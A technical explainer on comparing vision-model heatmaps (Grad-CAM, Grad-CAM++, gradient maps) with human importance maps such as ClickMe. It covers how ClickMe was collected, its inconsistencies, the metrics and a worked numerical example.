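# Scoring the heatmap explanations of vision models against human importance maps such as ClickMe

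## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to answer

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a number, called the class score, for each category it has learned. It predicts the category with the highest score. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and much of the research on explaining them uses ImageNet, a collection of well over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. Training sets a network's millions of weights automatically, so an engineer who reads them learns very little about why the network classified a particular photograph as a husky.

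A heatmap, also called a saliency map or an attribution map, is a common way to try to explain a vision model's output. It scores how much each location in the image counted in that output. Researchers have many methods for making heatmaps, and these often disagree about the same photograph. There is no independent record of what the network used, and so no obvious way to check a heatmap. One popular substitute is to ask people which parts of the image matter for recognising the object, then measure how closely the heatmap matches their answers.

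### The two maps

Suppose a classification network correctly labels a photograph of a husky standing on snow. Before computing the class scores, the network computes feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers. Each grid records how strongly some learned pattern is present at each place in the image. One grid might respond to pointed ears and another to white, textureless ground. The network combines many such grids to compute the husky score.

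Most heatmap methods discussed here also use gradients. A gradient is a derivative: it gives the rate at which the husky score would change if one number inside the network, or one pixel of the photograph, changed slightly. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, write the simplest heatmap of this kind as

$$\text{heatmap}(u) = \frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_u}$$

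where $x$ is the image, $u$ a pixel, and $z_c(x)$ the score for class $c$ before the network converts its scores into probabilities. This is a gradient map. Grad-CAM, the most familiar alternative, works on the feature maps of a chosen layer and weights each one by its average gradient for the class. Its result is a blurrier patch, perhaps over the dog's head and some of the snow beside it.

A heatmap always explains the score of one class $c$, by convention the class that the model predicted, but the request is still ambiguous. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and finds no consensus on which question a heatmap should answer. The dog's face might be a good answer to the first but a poor answer to the second, since both breeds have faces. Heatmaps are also limited in that they show "where" the evidence is but not "what" it is, a distinction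 Fel (2024) draws in *Sparks of Explainability*. A bright patch on the muzzle could come from a network that responds to the muzzle's shape or from one that responds to the texture of fur.

A human importance map has the same format as a model's heatmap, but it marks the image regions that people consider useful for recognising the object. *Learning What and Where to Attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) presents the largest collection for ImageNet, with nearly half a million maps gathered through ClickMe, an online game in which players paint the informative parts of a picture. ClickMe maps of animals nearly always emphasise the face, so the husky's map would probably be bright around the eyes, ears and muzzle, dimmer along the body and dark over the snow.

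Researchers call the similarity between the two maps alignment, plausibility or human agreement. We use "human agreement" from here on.

### The procedure

Scoring a set of heatmaps takes six steps, whichever software or dataset a researcher prefers.

1. Choose the human target. For the husky this could be a ClickMe map, a record of where viewers' eyes rested, or a hand-drawn outline of the dog.

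2. Produce the heatmap. This means fixing the model, the heatmap method, any settings of the method (Grad-CAM needs a layer) and the class to explain.

3. Prepare both maps. A heatmap from a late layer may have only 14 × 14 cells, while the ClickMe images measure 256 × 256 pixels, so one map has to change size. Researchers often blur the maps too, because a player's brush strokes are only roughly where the player meant them to be. Linsley and colleagues used a blurring window 49 pixels wide.

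4. Apply a similarity metric and average over images. Linsley and colleagues used rank correlation, which orders the locations in each map from least to most important and compares the two orderings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order.

5. Find out what counts as low and high. In ClickMe, two players' maps of the same image had an average correlation of 0.58, which serves as the human ceiling. Two players' maps of two different images still correlated at 0.18. That is the shuffled baseline, and it shows what shared habits alone produce, such as painting near the middle.

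6. Interpret the result in the light of the question that prompted the exercise.

Suppose the husky classifier averages 0.30 over a few thousand images (an invented figure). That score can seem weak or respectable, depending on which of three correct descriptions is used. It looks weak on the scale from −1 to 1, respectable as about half of the human ceiling, and weak as only 0.12 above the score for maps of unrelated pictures.

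In symbols, the outcome of steps 1 to 4 is

$$\text{score}(f, e, g, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m\big(e(f, x_i, c_i),\, g(x_i)\big)$$

with $f$ for the model, $e$ for the heatmap method, $g$ for the human target, $m$ for the metric together with the preparation, and $N$ images $x_i$ with explained classes $c_i$. Stefani and colleagues give nearly this expression and present it as a function of the model and the heatmap method. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, start from the other end: they treat the model as given and list the method, the target, the metric and any threshold as the "configuration" behind a score. Each notation puts some of the dependencies in the foreground, and a reader needs all of them.

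### Three questions, one number

Researchers compute this score for three different purposes, and papers do not always make clear which one they have in mind.

One purpose is to compare heatmap methods on a single model. In *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes*, Echevarrieta-Catalan, Ribas-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) applied Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each location's positive gradient separately, to the same pretrained network and compared the results with ClickMe maps of 2,982 images. The mean rank correlation was 0.370 for Grad-CAM and 0.134 for Grad-CAM++. On structural similarity, a metric that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, Grad-CAM++ had a slightly higher mean (0.271 against 0.262) but a lower median (0.183 against 0.225). The network recognised the images in the same way in both cases, so the gap in rank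 correlation reflects the two methods and cannot show that the network is more or less like a person.

Another purpose is to find out which model is more human-like by comparing models under a single heatmap method. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) does this by correlating smoothed gradient maps from a large set of networks with human maps, image by image. Agreement fell as networks advanced beyond human accuracy. The best match came from a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial attacks (images deliberately altered to fool it), which captured about half of the variance in the human maps. These conclusions about the networks depend on the gradient map being an equally good guide to each of them.

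The remaining purpose, and the main one for Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues, is to test whether a change helped. They inserted "artificial astrocytes", units modelled on a type of brain cell, into an early layer of their network to amplify some signals and damp others. With Grad-CAM, mean structural similarity to the ClickMe maps rose from 0.262 to 0.436, while mean rank correlation rose only from 0.370 to 0.378 and its median stayed at 0.401. These results are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the astrocyte settings that maximised overlap with the human maps, separately for each heatmap method and metric. They also advise using the modified layer only for explanation and leaving classification to the original network. The heatmap therefore comes from a network that does not make the predictions, so the astrocytes are more fairly described as an addition to the heatmap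 method than as an improvement to the model.

### Why the score has no single owner

A model does not have a level of human agreement in the way that it has an accuracy. Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023) provide the clearest evidence of this in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*. They note that earlier studies had tried several heatmap methods on one architecture or one method on several architectures. They instead applied two methods to each of four ImageNet models. The methods were Grad-CAM and XRAI, which assigns importance to whole regions. Two of the models were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and two were transformers, which cut it into patches and let the patches exchange information. They compared the heatmaps with human attention masks for 100 images using intersection over union, which is the area that both maps mark divided by the area that at least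 one of them marks.

| Model | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet B6 | convolutional | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| CaiT | transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |

Swin-T appears more human-like than EfficientNet when the heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, but less human-like when they come from XRAI, and both differences are statistically significant. Morrison and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept only the images on which all four models predicted the same class. Neither method scores best on every model. Grad-CAM has a higher average score than XRAI, 0.192 to 0.145, but a lower score on EfficientNet.

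The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that convolutional networks agree more with people than transformers do under XRAI, and less under Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM claim is hard to reconcile with the table, where CaiT, a transformer, comes last under that method and the two transformers average about 0.18, against 0.20 for the two convolutional networks. Only one transformer changes places. Morrison and colleagues rightly call the work preliminary, since it uses 100 images and a single choice of Grad-CAM layer for each model. But one solid reversal is enough to show that the scores don't measure a property of the model alone, because such a property could not reverse when the method changed.

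The choice of human map can affect the result just as much. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) compared maps from Clicktionary, the two-player forerunner of ClickMe, with SALICON, a dataset of where people direct their attention when they view a picture without a task. The correlation was 0.14, so a heatmap that reproduced the Clicktionary maps exactly would score about that against SALICON and appear to fail, even though both sets of maps come from people.

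Each of the three uses requires holding different things fixed. A comparison of heatmap methods needs one model and one human target, a comparison of models needs one heatmap method and one target, and a test of a change needs everything except the change to stay the same. The metric and the preparation must also stay the same in every case. Karagoz and colleagues, who worked with annotated regions instead of importance maps, found that on chest scans the rankings from continuous heatmaps and from thresholded ones were slightly negatively related (a Kendall's τ of −0.17, where 1 means identical order).

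Using the same explanation method for every model is difficult when their architectures differ. Stefani and colleagues use Grad-CAM and two related methods for convolutional networks, and separate relevance-propagation methods for transformers and for Vision Mamba, a newer design. There are good technical reasons for this, but a gap in scores between two families then reflects both the architecture and the method.

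Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, came closer to a clean comparison. They trained four captioning models on the same data with the same settings, varying only the part that reads the image and the part that writes the text, and compared the models' internal attention weights with the eye movements of 49 people. Models that used an LSTM, an older recurrent design, to write the text reached 81–89% of the agreement between one person and another. Those that used a transformer reached 47–74%. The maps were still not quite equivalent, because the LSTM has one attention map for each word, whereas the transformer has 32 at each step. The researchers kept whichever of the 32 best matched the human data. That rule favoured the transformers, and they still scored lower, so the result probably holds.

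### Faithfulness and human agreement

Faithfulness is the degree to which a heatmap shows what the model's output depended on. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, call much the same idea "fidelity". Human agreement is the measured similarity between a heatmap and a human importance map, and it does not require the heatmap to be faithful. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, likewise distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, their word for how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and warn that a convincing map may misrepresent the features the model uses.

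A heatmap can be faithful to the network without agreeing with human importance maps. Suppose that every husky photograph in the training set came from one agency, which prints a watermark in the lower left corner, and that the network learned to identify huskies by the watermark. Erasing the watermark from the photograph of the husky on snow would make the husky score collapse, while blurring the dog's face would barely change it. A heatmap with a single bright spot over the watermark would then be faithful, but its human agreement would be very poor because no ClickMe player would paint there. A heatmap that highlights the eyes and muzzle would have excellent human agreement but be wrong about the network, so ranking the two by ClickMe score would favor the unfaithful one.

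It is easy to build a classifier that relies on something other than the object it classifies. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) uses a husky-versus-wolf task in which the classifier relies on the background, snow or grass, rather than the animal. The heatmap is meant to help a person notice this bias, which it can do only by highlighting different regions from those the person would have marked.

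Measurements on ordinary classifiers also show that a map can look more human yet be less faithful to the model. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) measured the two properties separately and included maps of human attention as candidate heatmaps. For image classification, these maps were less faithful to the models than the maps from Grad-CAM methods, although no heatmap could be expected to look more human.

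## Choosing the human target: how ClickMe was made and what it records

ClickMe began as a game for two people. *Clicktionary* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) paired participants online to identify photographs. The teacher could see the photograph and dragged a mouse to reveal patches of 18 × 18 pixels to the student. The student started with a black image and typed guesses until one was right. A general answer was enough, such as "dog" for a border collie. The players swapped roles after every round, and teams did better when they needed fewer patches.

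The student's correct guess gave the researchers a moment from which to measure importance. If the round took $j$ patches, the $i$-th patch scored

$$\text{importance} = \frac{i}{j}$$

so the patch just before recognition scored 1 and the first of twenty scored 0.05. The aim was to favour the parts that tipped the student into recognising the object. The formula has an awkward consequence, though. A sensible teacher shows the most telling part first, and that part then gets the lowest weight. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, describe the Clicktionary maps differently, as the probability that a participant clicked each pixel, so anyone who reuses the maps should find out which version they have.

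Sixty people played the game, using 200 ImageNet photographs and ten pictures from an earlier study. It could not grow much beyond that because pairing players was too hard. ClickMe solved this by replacing the student with a neural network.

### A round of ClickMe

Each round showed the player one ImageNet photograph with its category written above it. The instructions were to paint the parts most informative for recognising that category. After the first click, the game placed a translucent square of 14 × 14 pixels, called a bubble, wherever the cursor went, and the player could not pause the painting. Linsley and colleagues chose this design partly to stop players from painting isolated specks, but it also meant that a player who moved from a husky's muzzle to its tail painted a strip of its flank on the way.

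Meanwhile the network classified the object from the painted parts alone. It received patches of 21 × 21 pixels, more than twice the area of the player's bubbles, because the researchers wanted it to recognize the object within a few seconds. Fel and colleagues identify the network as VGG16, a convolutional network already a few years old. The round ended when the correct category entered the network's top five predictions or after seven seconds. Points depended on the share of time left, so a failed round earned nothing. The site also ran 25 contests with gift cards for the top scorers.

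The game ran from 1 February to 24 September 2017. Its 1,235 players averaged 380 images each and placed over 35 million bubbles. They produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, or about 74 bubbles per map and 2.4 maps per image. When only two people have painted an image, the share of players who chose a given spot can only be zero, a half or one. Much of the smooth gradation in the human map that a heatmap has to match therefore comes from blurring, and very little comes from fine human judgements of importance.

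The network recognised the object in about half of the rounds. The ClickMe paper's appendix gives the network's success rate as 47%, but a figure caption gives 47% as the share of rounds that ran out of time, which would make the success rate 53%. The 200 most frequent players had a success rate of 53.6%, so the caption may be right if those players supplied most of the data. Either way, the researchers kept the maps from failed rounds. That was reasonable, since a person can pick good features that VGG16 could not use, but for roughly half of the maps there is no direct evidence that the painted parts were enough for recognition.

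### Did players learn what the network wanted?

Players earned points only when VGG16 succeeded, so they had a reason to learn what it responded to. If they learned this, ClickMe is partly a map of what VGG16 responds to, and comparing other networks with it is partly circular.

Linsley and colleagues argue that this did not happen. They note that the average player saw 380 images in a game with 1,000 categories, and that players did not know how the game revealed their bubbles to the network. They also looked for improvement over time. Among the 200 most frequent players, the network succeeded in 53.64% of rounds in the first half of each player's history and 53.61% in the second half. The rate was 49.30% in the first ten rounds and 52.20% in the next ten, a difference that was not significant.

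These checks make a large effect unlikely but don't rule out a small one. A player doesn't have to see every category to discover that faces work well for animals. Measuring success within seven seconds could also miss some learning, because the game rewarded speed and players could have become faster without succeeding more often. The comparison of halves would miss anything that players learned in their first few dozen rounds, and the early figures suggest some learning. The success rate rose by 2.9 points between the first ten rounds and the next ten, and both rates were below the long-run average of 53.6%. By a rough calculation, a rise of that size among 200 players is just short of the usual threshold for significance. Players may have just been getting used to the brush, which would be harmless.

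Better evidence comes from Clicktionary, the game with a human partner. Ten images appeared in both games, and the two sets of maps correlated at 0.59, about as high as the 0.55 that Linsley and colleagues had found between two separate Clicktionary experiments. If ClickMe players had adapted heavily to VGG16, their maps should have matched those from the human pairs less well. However, ten images is a small sample for a dataset of nearly 200,000. The main text of the ClickMe paper describes the game as including all the Clicktionary images, which suggests a broader check, but according to the appendix the comparison used ten.

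VGG16 also determined when painting stopped, which none of these checks address. Players left only a short trail of bubbles on images that it recognised quickly, but painted for the full seven seconds on images that were hard for it to recognise. The size of a painted region therefore partly reflects how easy the image was for VGG16, even if players ignored the network when choosing where to paint.

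### The masking experiment

Players can agree about which parts matter and still all be wrong, so Linsley and colleagues tested whether the painted parts really help people. They hid most of each picture and left visible only the regions that a map ranked highest. They recruited 120 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into two equal groups. One group saw regions from ClickMe maps, and the other saw regions from SALICON, the task-free viewing dataset, which tracks people's attention through mouse movements on 10,000 photographs.

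Each group judged 80 photographs, half of animals (birds, zebras, elephants and cats) and half of household objects (tables, couches, refrigerators and umbrellas). The researchers expanded the visible region from the most important pixel in the map, favouring pixels of high importance, and filled the rest of the picture with scrambled noise. Both kinds of map revealed the same number of pixels, and the visible region always appeared in the centre so that nobody had to search for it. The picture stayed on screen for 400 milliseconds, and people had 550 milliseconds in total to press a key for "animal" or "not animal".

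People who saw ClickMe regions reached their best accuracy when 40% of the important features were visible, which was 6% of the image's pixels. People who saw SALICON regions reached their best accuracy only when the whole image was visible.

This shows only that a small ClickMe region is enough for a person to tell an animal from a household object at a glance. The researchers did not remove the ClickMe regions and test people on what remained, so the experiment can't show that those regions are necessary. An eye may be enough to identify an animal but of little use for telling a husky from a malamute, which is the sort of distinction ImageNet requires. SALICON was also a fairly easy comparison, because people who look at a picture without a task may attend to something other than the labelled object. Comparing ClickMe regions with random parts of the animal's body would have been a harder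 test. All the participants were people, so the result is not evidence of what a network needs.

### Faces, fronts and the middle of the picture

Players emphasised faces even in animals whose faces are not prominent, such as snakes. For vehicles, they favoured the front and distinctive parts such as engines, cockpits and wheels. Fel and colleagues add that players chose little background, and that for tools and similar objects they picked the part that makes the object usable, like the blade of a shovel. The average of all the maps is brightest near the centre.

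It is hard to know how much of this reflects what people need to recognise things. A dog's face is informative, but faces also attract attention whether or not they are relevant, as Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) note in their review of research on scene viewing in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*. A player given seven seconds and the label "husky" may also mark whatever is conventionally thought to make a dog a dog. Players saw no alternative labels, so it is as unclear for the human map as for the heatmap whether it answers "Why Husky?" or "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" The rules did little to resolve this, since the network succeeded if the breed was among its top five guesses.

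The central brightness is probably there because photographers put their subject in the middle. A heatmap method that tends to highlight the centre of every image will show some agreement with the human maps for that reason alone.

### What other targets record

ClickMe is only one way to ask people what matters in an image. The alternatives differ in what a bright region stands for.

| Target | What people do | What a bright region records |
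|---|---|---|
| ClickMe | Paint parts of a labelled picture for a network | Players chose it as informative |
| Clicktionary | Reveal parts to a person who guesses | It appeared shortly before the correct guess |
| Eye fixations | Look at the picture, with or without a task | People's gaze rested there |
| SALICON | Move a cursor over the picture with no task | The cursor went there |
| Segmentation mask | Outline the object | It belongs to the object |
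| Gaze during explanation | Type reasons for a label while a device tracks the eyes | People looked there while explaining |

Eye tracking can mislead, as Müller and colleagues explain, although many researchers regard it as the best of these methods because people do not have to report on their own minds. People can often identify a scene at a glance, without moving their eyes, so they may never fixate on a region that is essential to recognition. They also fixate on places where an object seemed likely to be but wasn't, and they tend to look at the centre even when the relevant content is elsewhere.

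Mouse-based methods are cheaper than eye tracking and vary a great deal. SALICON's maps record only the cursor, although some later work describes them as eye movements. In a task that Müller and colleagues review, Das and colleagues (2017) showed people a blurred picture and let them sharpen parts of it by rubbing to answer a question. That procedure makes people explore the background, because they can't tell at first where the answer is. ClickMe players didn't need to do this because they could see the whole picture from the start.

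Unlike an importance map, a segmentation mask gives the husky's flank as much weight as its eyes, and it gives no weight to anything outside the outline. A heatmap that covers the whole dog will score well against it, while one confined to the muzzle will lose marks for missing the body, even if the network used only the muzzle. Mohseni and colleagues reduce this problem by combining selections from several annotators, but those annotators could still choose only parts inside the object's outline.

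Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, recorded where people looked while explaining image labels, to better match the purpose of an explanation. Twenty people first looked freely at 160 pictures. In a second session, they saw the same pictures with category labels and typed why each label fitted. Their gaze concentrated more on a few key features when they had to explain. The free-viewing session always came first, so familiarity with the pictures could explain some of the change, but the task is the more likely cause.

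For the benchmark, Yang and colleagues enlarged the group to 62 and asked two data scientists to rate the typed explanations. People whose gaze ranged more widely gave better explanations (a correlation of 0.48, after adjusting for their English), so the researchers dropped the 15 or so people with a narrower gaze and built the target from the rest. This is defensible if heatmaps are supposed to resemble good explanations, but the target then reflects how only one kind of viewer looks at a picture. A heatmap could score lower because it resembles the gaze of the people left out.

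### How much the task and the picture matter

Müller and colleagues tested how much the choice of human task changes the result. They asked 25 people to sort 60 photographs into six categories: two of objects (lighthouses and windmills), two of indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and two of landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). Each participant went through the photographs three times. In the first pass, they categorised each picture while an eye tracker followed their gaze. In the second, they deliberately looked at the most relevant parts, which the researchers call gaze-pointing. In the third, they drew a polygon around the relevant area.

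The researchers combined the participants' maps, kept the top 5% of each picture and measured its overlap with the top 5% of a Grad-CAM heatmap from ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network. An overlap of 1 means the two regions coincide. The table also gives, in brackets, the share of the picture that at least one participant selected.

| Human task | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
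| Spontaneous gaze | 0.40 (11.0%) | 0.20 (18.5%) | 0.13 (22.6%) |
| Gaze-pointing | 0.37 (9.1%) | 0.28 (20.9%) | 0.13 (26.2%) |
| Drawing | 0.53 (14.3%) | 0.31 (73.7%) | 0.06 (60.5%) |

The heatmaps are the same in every row, so differences within a column come from the human data. Drawing gives clearly the best match for objects and the lowest for landscapes, though the differences between tasks for landscapes are not statistically significant. Two randomly placed regions, each covering 5% of the image, would overlap by 0.05 on average, so the landscape drawings match Grad-CAM at about chance level.

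The drawings show why. Asked to mark what makes a desert a desert, some participants outlined all the sand and others outlined an arbitrary patch. For a lighthouse, people mostly selected the lighthouse and differed only in how carefully they traced it. This pattern depends on the metric, because when the researchers correlated the full maps, drawing scored higher than gaze for every type of picture.

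ImageNet consists mostly of objects, which suit a game like ClickMe, but it also has categories such as seashore and valley. Painting the informative part of those scenes is much like drawing a polygon on a desert, so their maps deserve less trust. Müller and colleagues suggest eye tracking for such pictures because the resulting maps vary less. They also warn that choosing a human task for its high similarity would be circular when similarity is what is being tested.

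Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive attention in artificial neural networks predicts human visual selectivity*, collected several human measures on the same images and asked how much they have in common. They used 25 photographs and six measures, which the appendix to that paper describes in detail. Three came from existing eye-tracking data: free viewing, a search for a named object and a search for whatever stood out. The other three were new:

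- People rated small circular patches of the picture for how informative or recognisable they were.
- People saw a red dot on the picture twice and judged whether it had moved. Places where they did this accurately scored highly.
- People placed a dot from memory, and the next person had to remember that answer, in chains of twenty. The dots drifted towards certain parts of the picture, and those parts scored highly.

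In a principal component analysis of the six maps, the single pattern that explains the most variation accounted for 53.3% of it, and the next accounted for 19.9%. Some of the remainder is noise, particularly in the memory task, where the data were least reliable. Even so, six reasonable ways of measuring which parts of a picture matter to people share only about half of their variation. The patch ratings are the closest of the six to ClickMe, since people judge how informative parts of the picture are in both.

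Langlois and colleagues used the shared pattern as one of their targets, a sensible way to avoid depending on a single task. The choice of measure still had some effect. Smoothed gradient-based heatmaps from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, significantly outperformed most rivals on the human measures except gaze during object search. In a separate speeded test, they found that people classified pictures more easily when a network's heatmap determined what stayed visible than when a control mask did. Like the ClickMe masking experiment, which used human maps instead of heatmaps, this test shows that the regions are useful to people.

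### Which images, and how many maps

The published descriptions of ClickMe disagree about whether it contains images from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photographs that researchers hold back from training. The disagreement affects anyone who wants to score heatmaps against ClickMe. Linsley and colleagues state that it contains none, and their count supports them, because the collection they prepared for the game had 1,281,167 images, exactly the size of ImageNet's standard training set. However, they also report discarding small images, which should have left fewer. Fel and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, describe ClickMe's 196,499 images as coming from both the training and validation sets, and they report scores for the validation images.

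The two statements cannot both be true of the same images, and neither paper resolves the conflict. This matters because an ordinary ImageNet classifier was trained on the training images and their labels, so its heatmaps for those images may differ from its heatmaps for new ones. It is safest to check the images against ImageNet's own lists before scoring any heatmaps.

The other inconsistency is in the number of maps. Linsley and colleagues divided the data into 329,036 pairs of images and maps for training, 17,841 for validation and 17,581 for testing. The total is 364,458, which is 108,488 fewer than the headline figure of 472,946 maps. The researchers excluded images that players had flagged for poor quality or a wrong label, but only about 5% of images were flagged, too few to explain the gap. They describe the validation and test sets as about 5% each, which fits the smaller total,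 so they probably filtered the data before dividing it.

There are also far more maps than images, so many images must have more than one map. If the researchers split the data by map rather than by image, the same photograph could be in both the training and test sets. This would inflate the score of a network trained on ClickMe maps, because it could have been trained on one player's map of a photograph and tested on another player's map of the same photograph. It would make little difference to the score of an ordinary classifier's heatmap.

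The ClickMe maps are public. The *Training* page of the Serre Lab, the Brown University group behind ClickMe, has code for loading the training set, and a copy of the page from December 2025 still had the instructions. The code returns each image with its category and one map at 224 × 224 pixels, slightly smaller than the 256 × 256 images in the game. It does not return the order of the bubbles or the identity of the players. One map per image is enough to score a heatmap, but measuring how well players agree requires a separate map from each player.

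## Producing the heatmap: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and gradient maps

Two researchers can score the same network against the same ClickMe maps, both report using Grad-CAM, and still be comparing different heatmaps, because Grad-CAM specifies a formula but not the layer, the class or the version of the class score. On a transformer, it also doesn't specify which of the network's numbers go into the formula.

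### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from one convolutional layer. The layer's $k$-th feature map is a grid of $Z$ cells, and $A^k_{ij}$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$. The method has five steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the class score for every cell, $g^k_{ij} = \partial z_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map.
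3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
4. Replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells.

Steps 1 to 4 in symbols are

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

The averaging in step 2 is exact when a network averages each of its last feature maps and adds up the averages with fixed class weights $v_k$, so that $z_c = \sum_k v_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$. Every cell in map $k$ then has the same gradient, $v_k/Z$, so the average equals the gradient at each cell. Before step 4, the cells of the heatmap add up to exactly the class score. ResNets work this way, apart from a constant term in the score. VGG16 has further layers between its last feature maps and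 the score, so its gradients vary from cell to cell and the average is an approximation.

Selvaraju and colleagues added step 4 to keep only the evidence for the class. Negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture, and the heatmaps located objects less well when the researchers kept those cells. Step 4 suits a comparison with ClickMe because its players also marked only evidence for the category.

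### Grad-CAM++

A plain average favours patterns that cover a lot of the image. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, illustrate this with three feature maps of 80 cells. A pattern fills 15 cells of the first, 4 of the second and 2 of the third, and the gradient is 1 wherever the pattern appears. The Grad-CAM weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern almost disappears from the heatmap, even if it is a second husky further away. Their alternative is a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

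$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^k_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$$

To find each $\alpha$, they require the weights to reproduce the class score as they would in a network that averages its feature maps, $Y = \sum_k w_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$. Here $Y$ can be any smooth version of the score. Differentiating twice with respect to a single cell, and setting the ReLU aside, they arrive at

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \Big(\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\Big)\dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

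Second and third derivatives of a deep network are awkward to compute. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid them by setting $Y = \exp(z_c)$ and assuming that only linear and ReLU operations lie between the feature maps and the score. The score then changes along a straight line for small changes in a cell, its own second derivative is zero, and each derivative of $Y$ simply brings in another factor of $g$. The second derivative is $e^{z_c}g^2$ and the third is $e^{z_c}g^3$, which leaves

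$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

wherever $g$ is not zero, and $\alpha = 0$ elsewhere. Some papers describe Grad-CAM++ as a method that uses second-order gradients. That is true of the derivation, but the code needs only the ordinary gradient.

### A worked example

Take a 2 × 2 grid with two feature maps. The first responds to the husky's face, in the top left, and the second to snow, in the bottom right:

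$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 1 & 4\end{pmatrix},\quad g^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0.01\\ 0.01 & 0.01\end{pmatrix},\quad g^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.03 & -0.03\\ 0.02 & 0.02\end{pmatrix}$$

More of the snow pattern in the bottom row would raise the husky score, but more of it in the top row would lower the score by a larger amount. Grad-CAM averages these gradients and gives snow a weight of −0.005. The weighted sum is

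$$0.01\,A^1 - 0.005\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & 0.01\\ -0.005 & -0.02\end{pmatrix}$$

and step 4 sets the bottom row to zero.

Grad-CAM++ also uses the sum of each feature map, which is 5 for both. The face cells have $\alpha = 1/(2 + 0.05) = 0.488$, so the face weight is $4 \times 0.488 \times 0.01 = 0.0195$. Only two of the snow gradients are positive. Their $\alpha$ is $1/(2+0.1) = 0.476$, so the snow weight is $2 \times 0.476 \times 0.02 = 0.0190$. The table gives the final heatmaps, each divided by its largest value. The last row is ordinary Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before averaging.

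| Method | Face weight | Snow weight | Top row of map | Bottom row of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0100 | −0.0050 | 1.00, 0.25 | 0, 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0195 | 0.0190 | 1.00, 0.25 | 0.24, 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, positive gradients only | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 1.00, 0.25 | 0.25, 1.00 |

Grad-CAM's heatmap suggests that the network relies on the face, while Grad-CAM++'s suggests that it relies on the snow almost as much. The Grad-CAM++ heatmap is easier to justify here, because the snow lies where the gradient for the snow feature map is positive. But if the snow were in the top row, where that gradient is negative, Grad-CAM++ would give the feature map the same positive weight and still highlight the snow. Both methods reduce each feature map's gradients to a single number, so they don't account for whether the pattern appears where it raises the class score or where it lowers it.

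At the last layer of a ResNet, every cell in a feature map has the same gradient, so the gradients within a map cannot differ in sign. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ still differ there, because Grad-CAM subtracts the feature maps with negative weights and Grad-CAM++ leaves them out.

### Is Grad-CAM++ a separate method?

The last two rows of the table are nearly identical. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) argues that this is generally true.

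Lerma and Lucas argue, in part, that the derivation of Grad-CAM++ fails. The requirement on $Y$ gives one equation per class for a very large number of unknown $\alpha$s, so it has infinitely many solutions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also treat $\alpha$ as a constant when they differentiate, although it depends on the cells. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $\alpha = x$. These objections look correct to us, but a badly derived formula could still produce good heatmaps.

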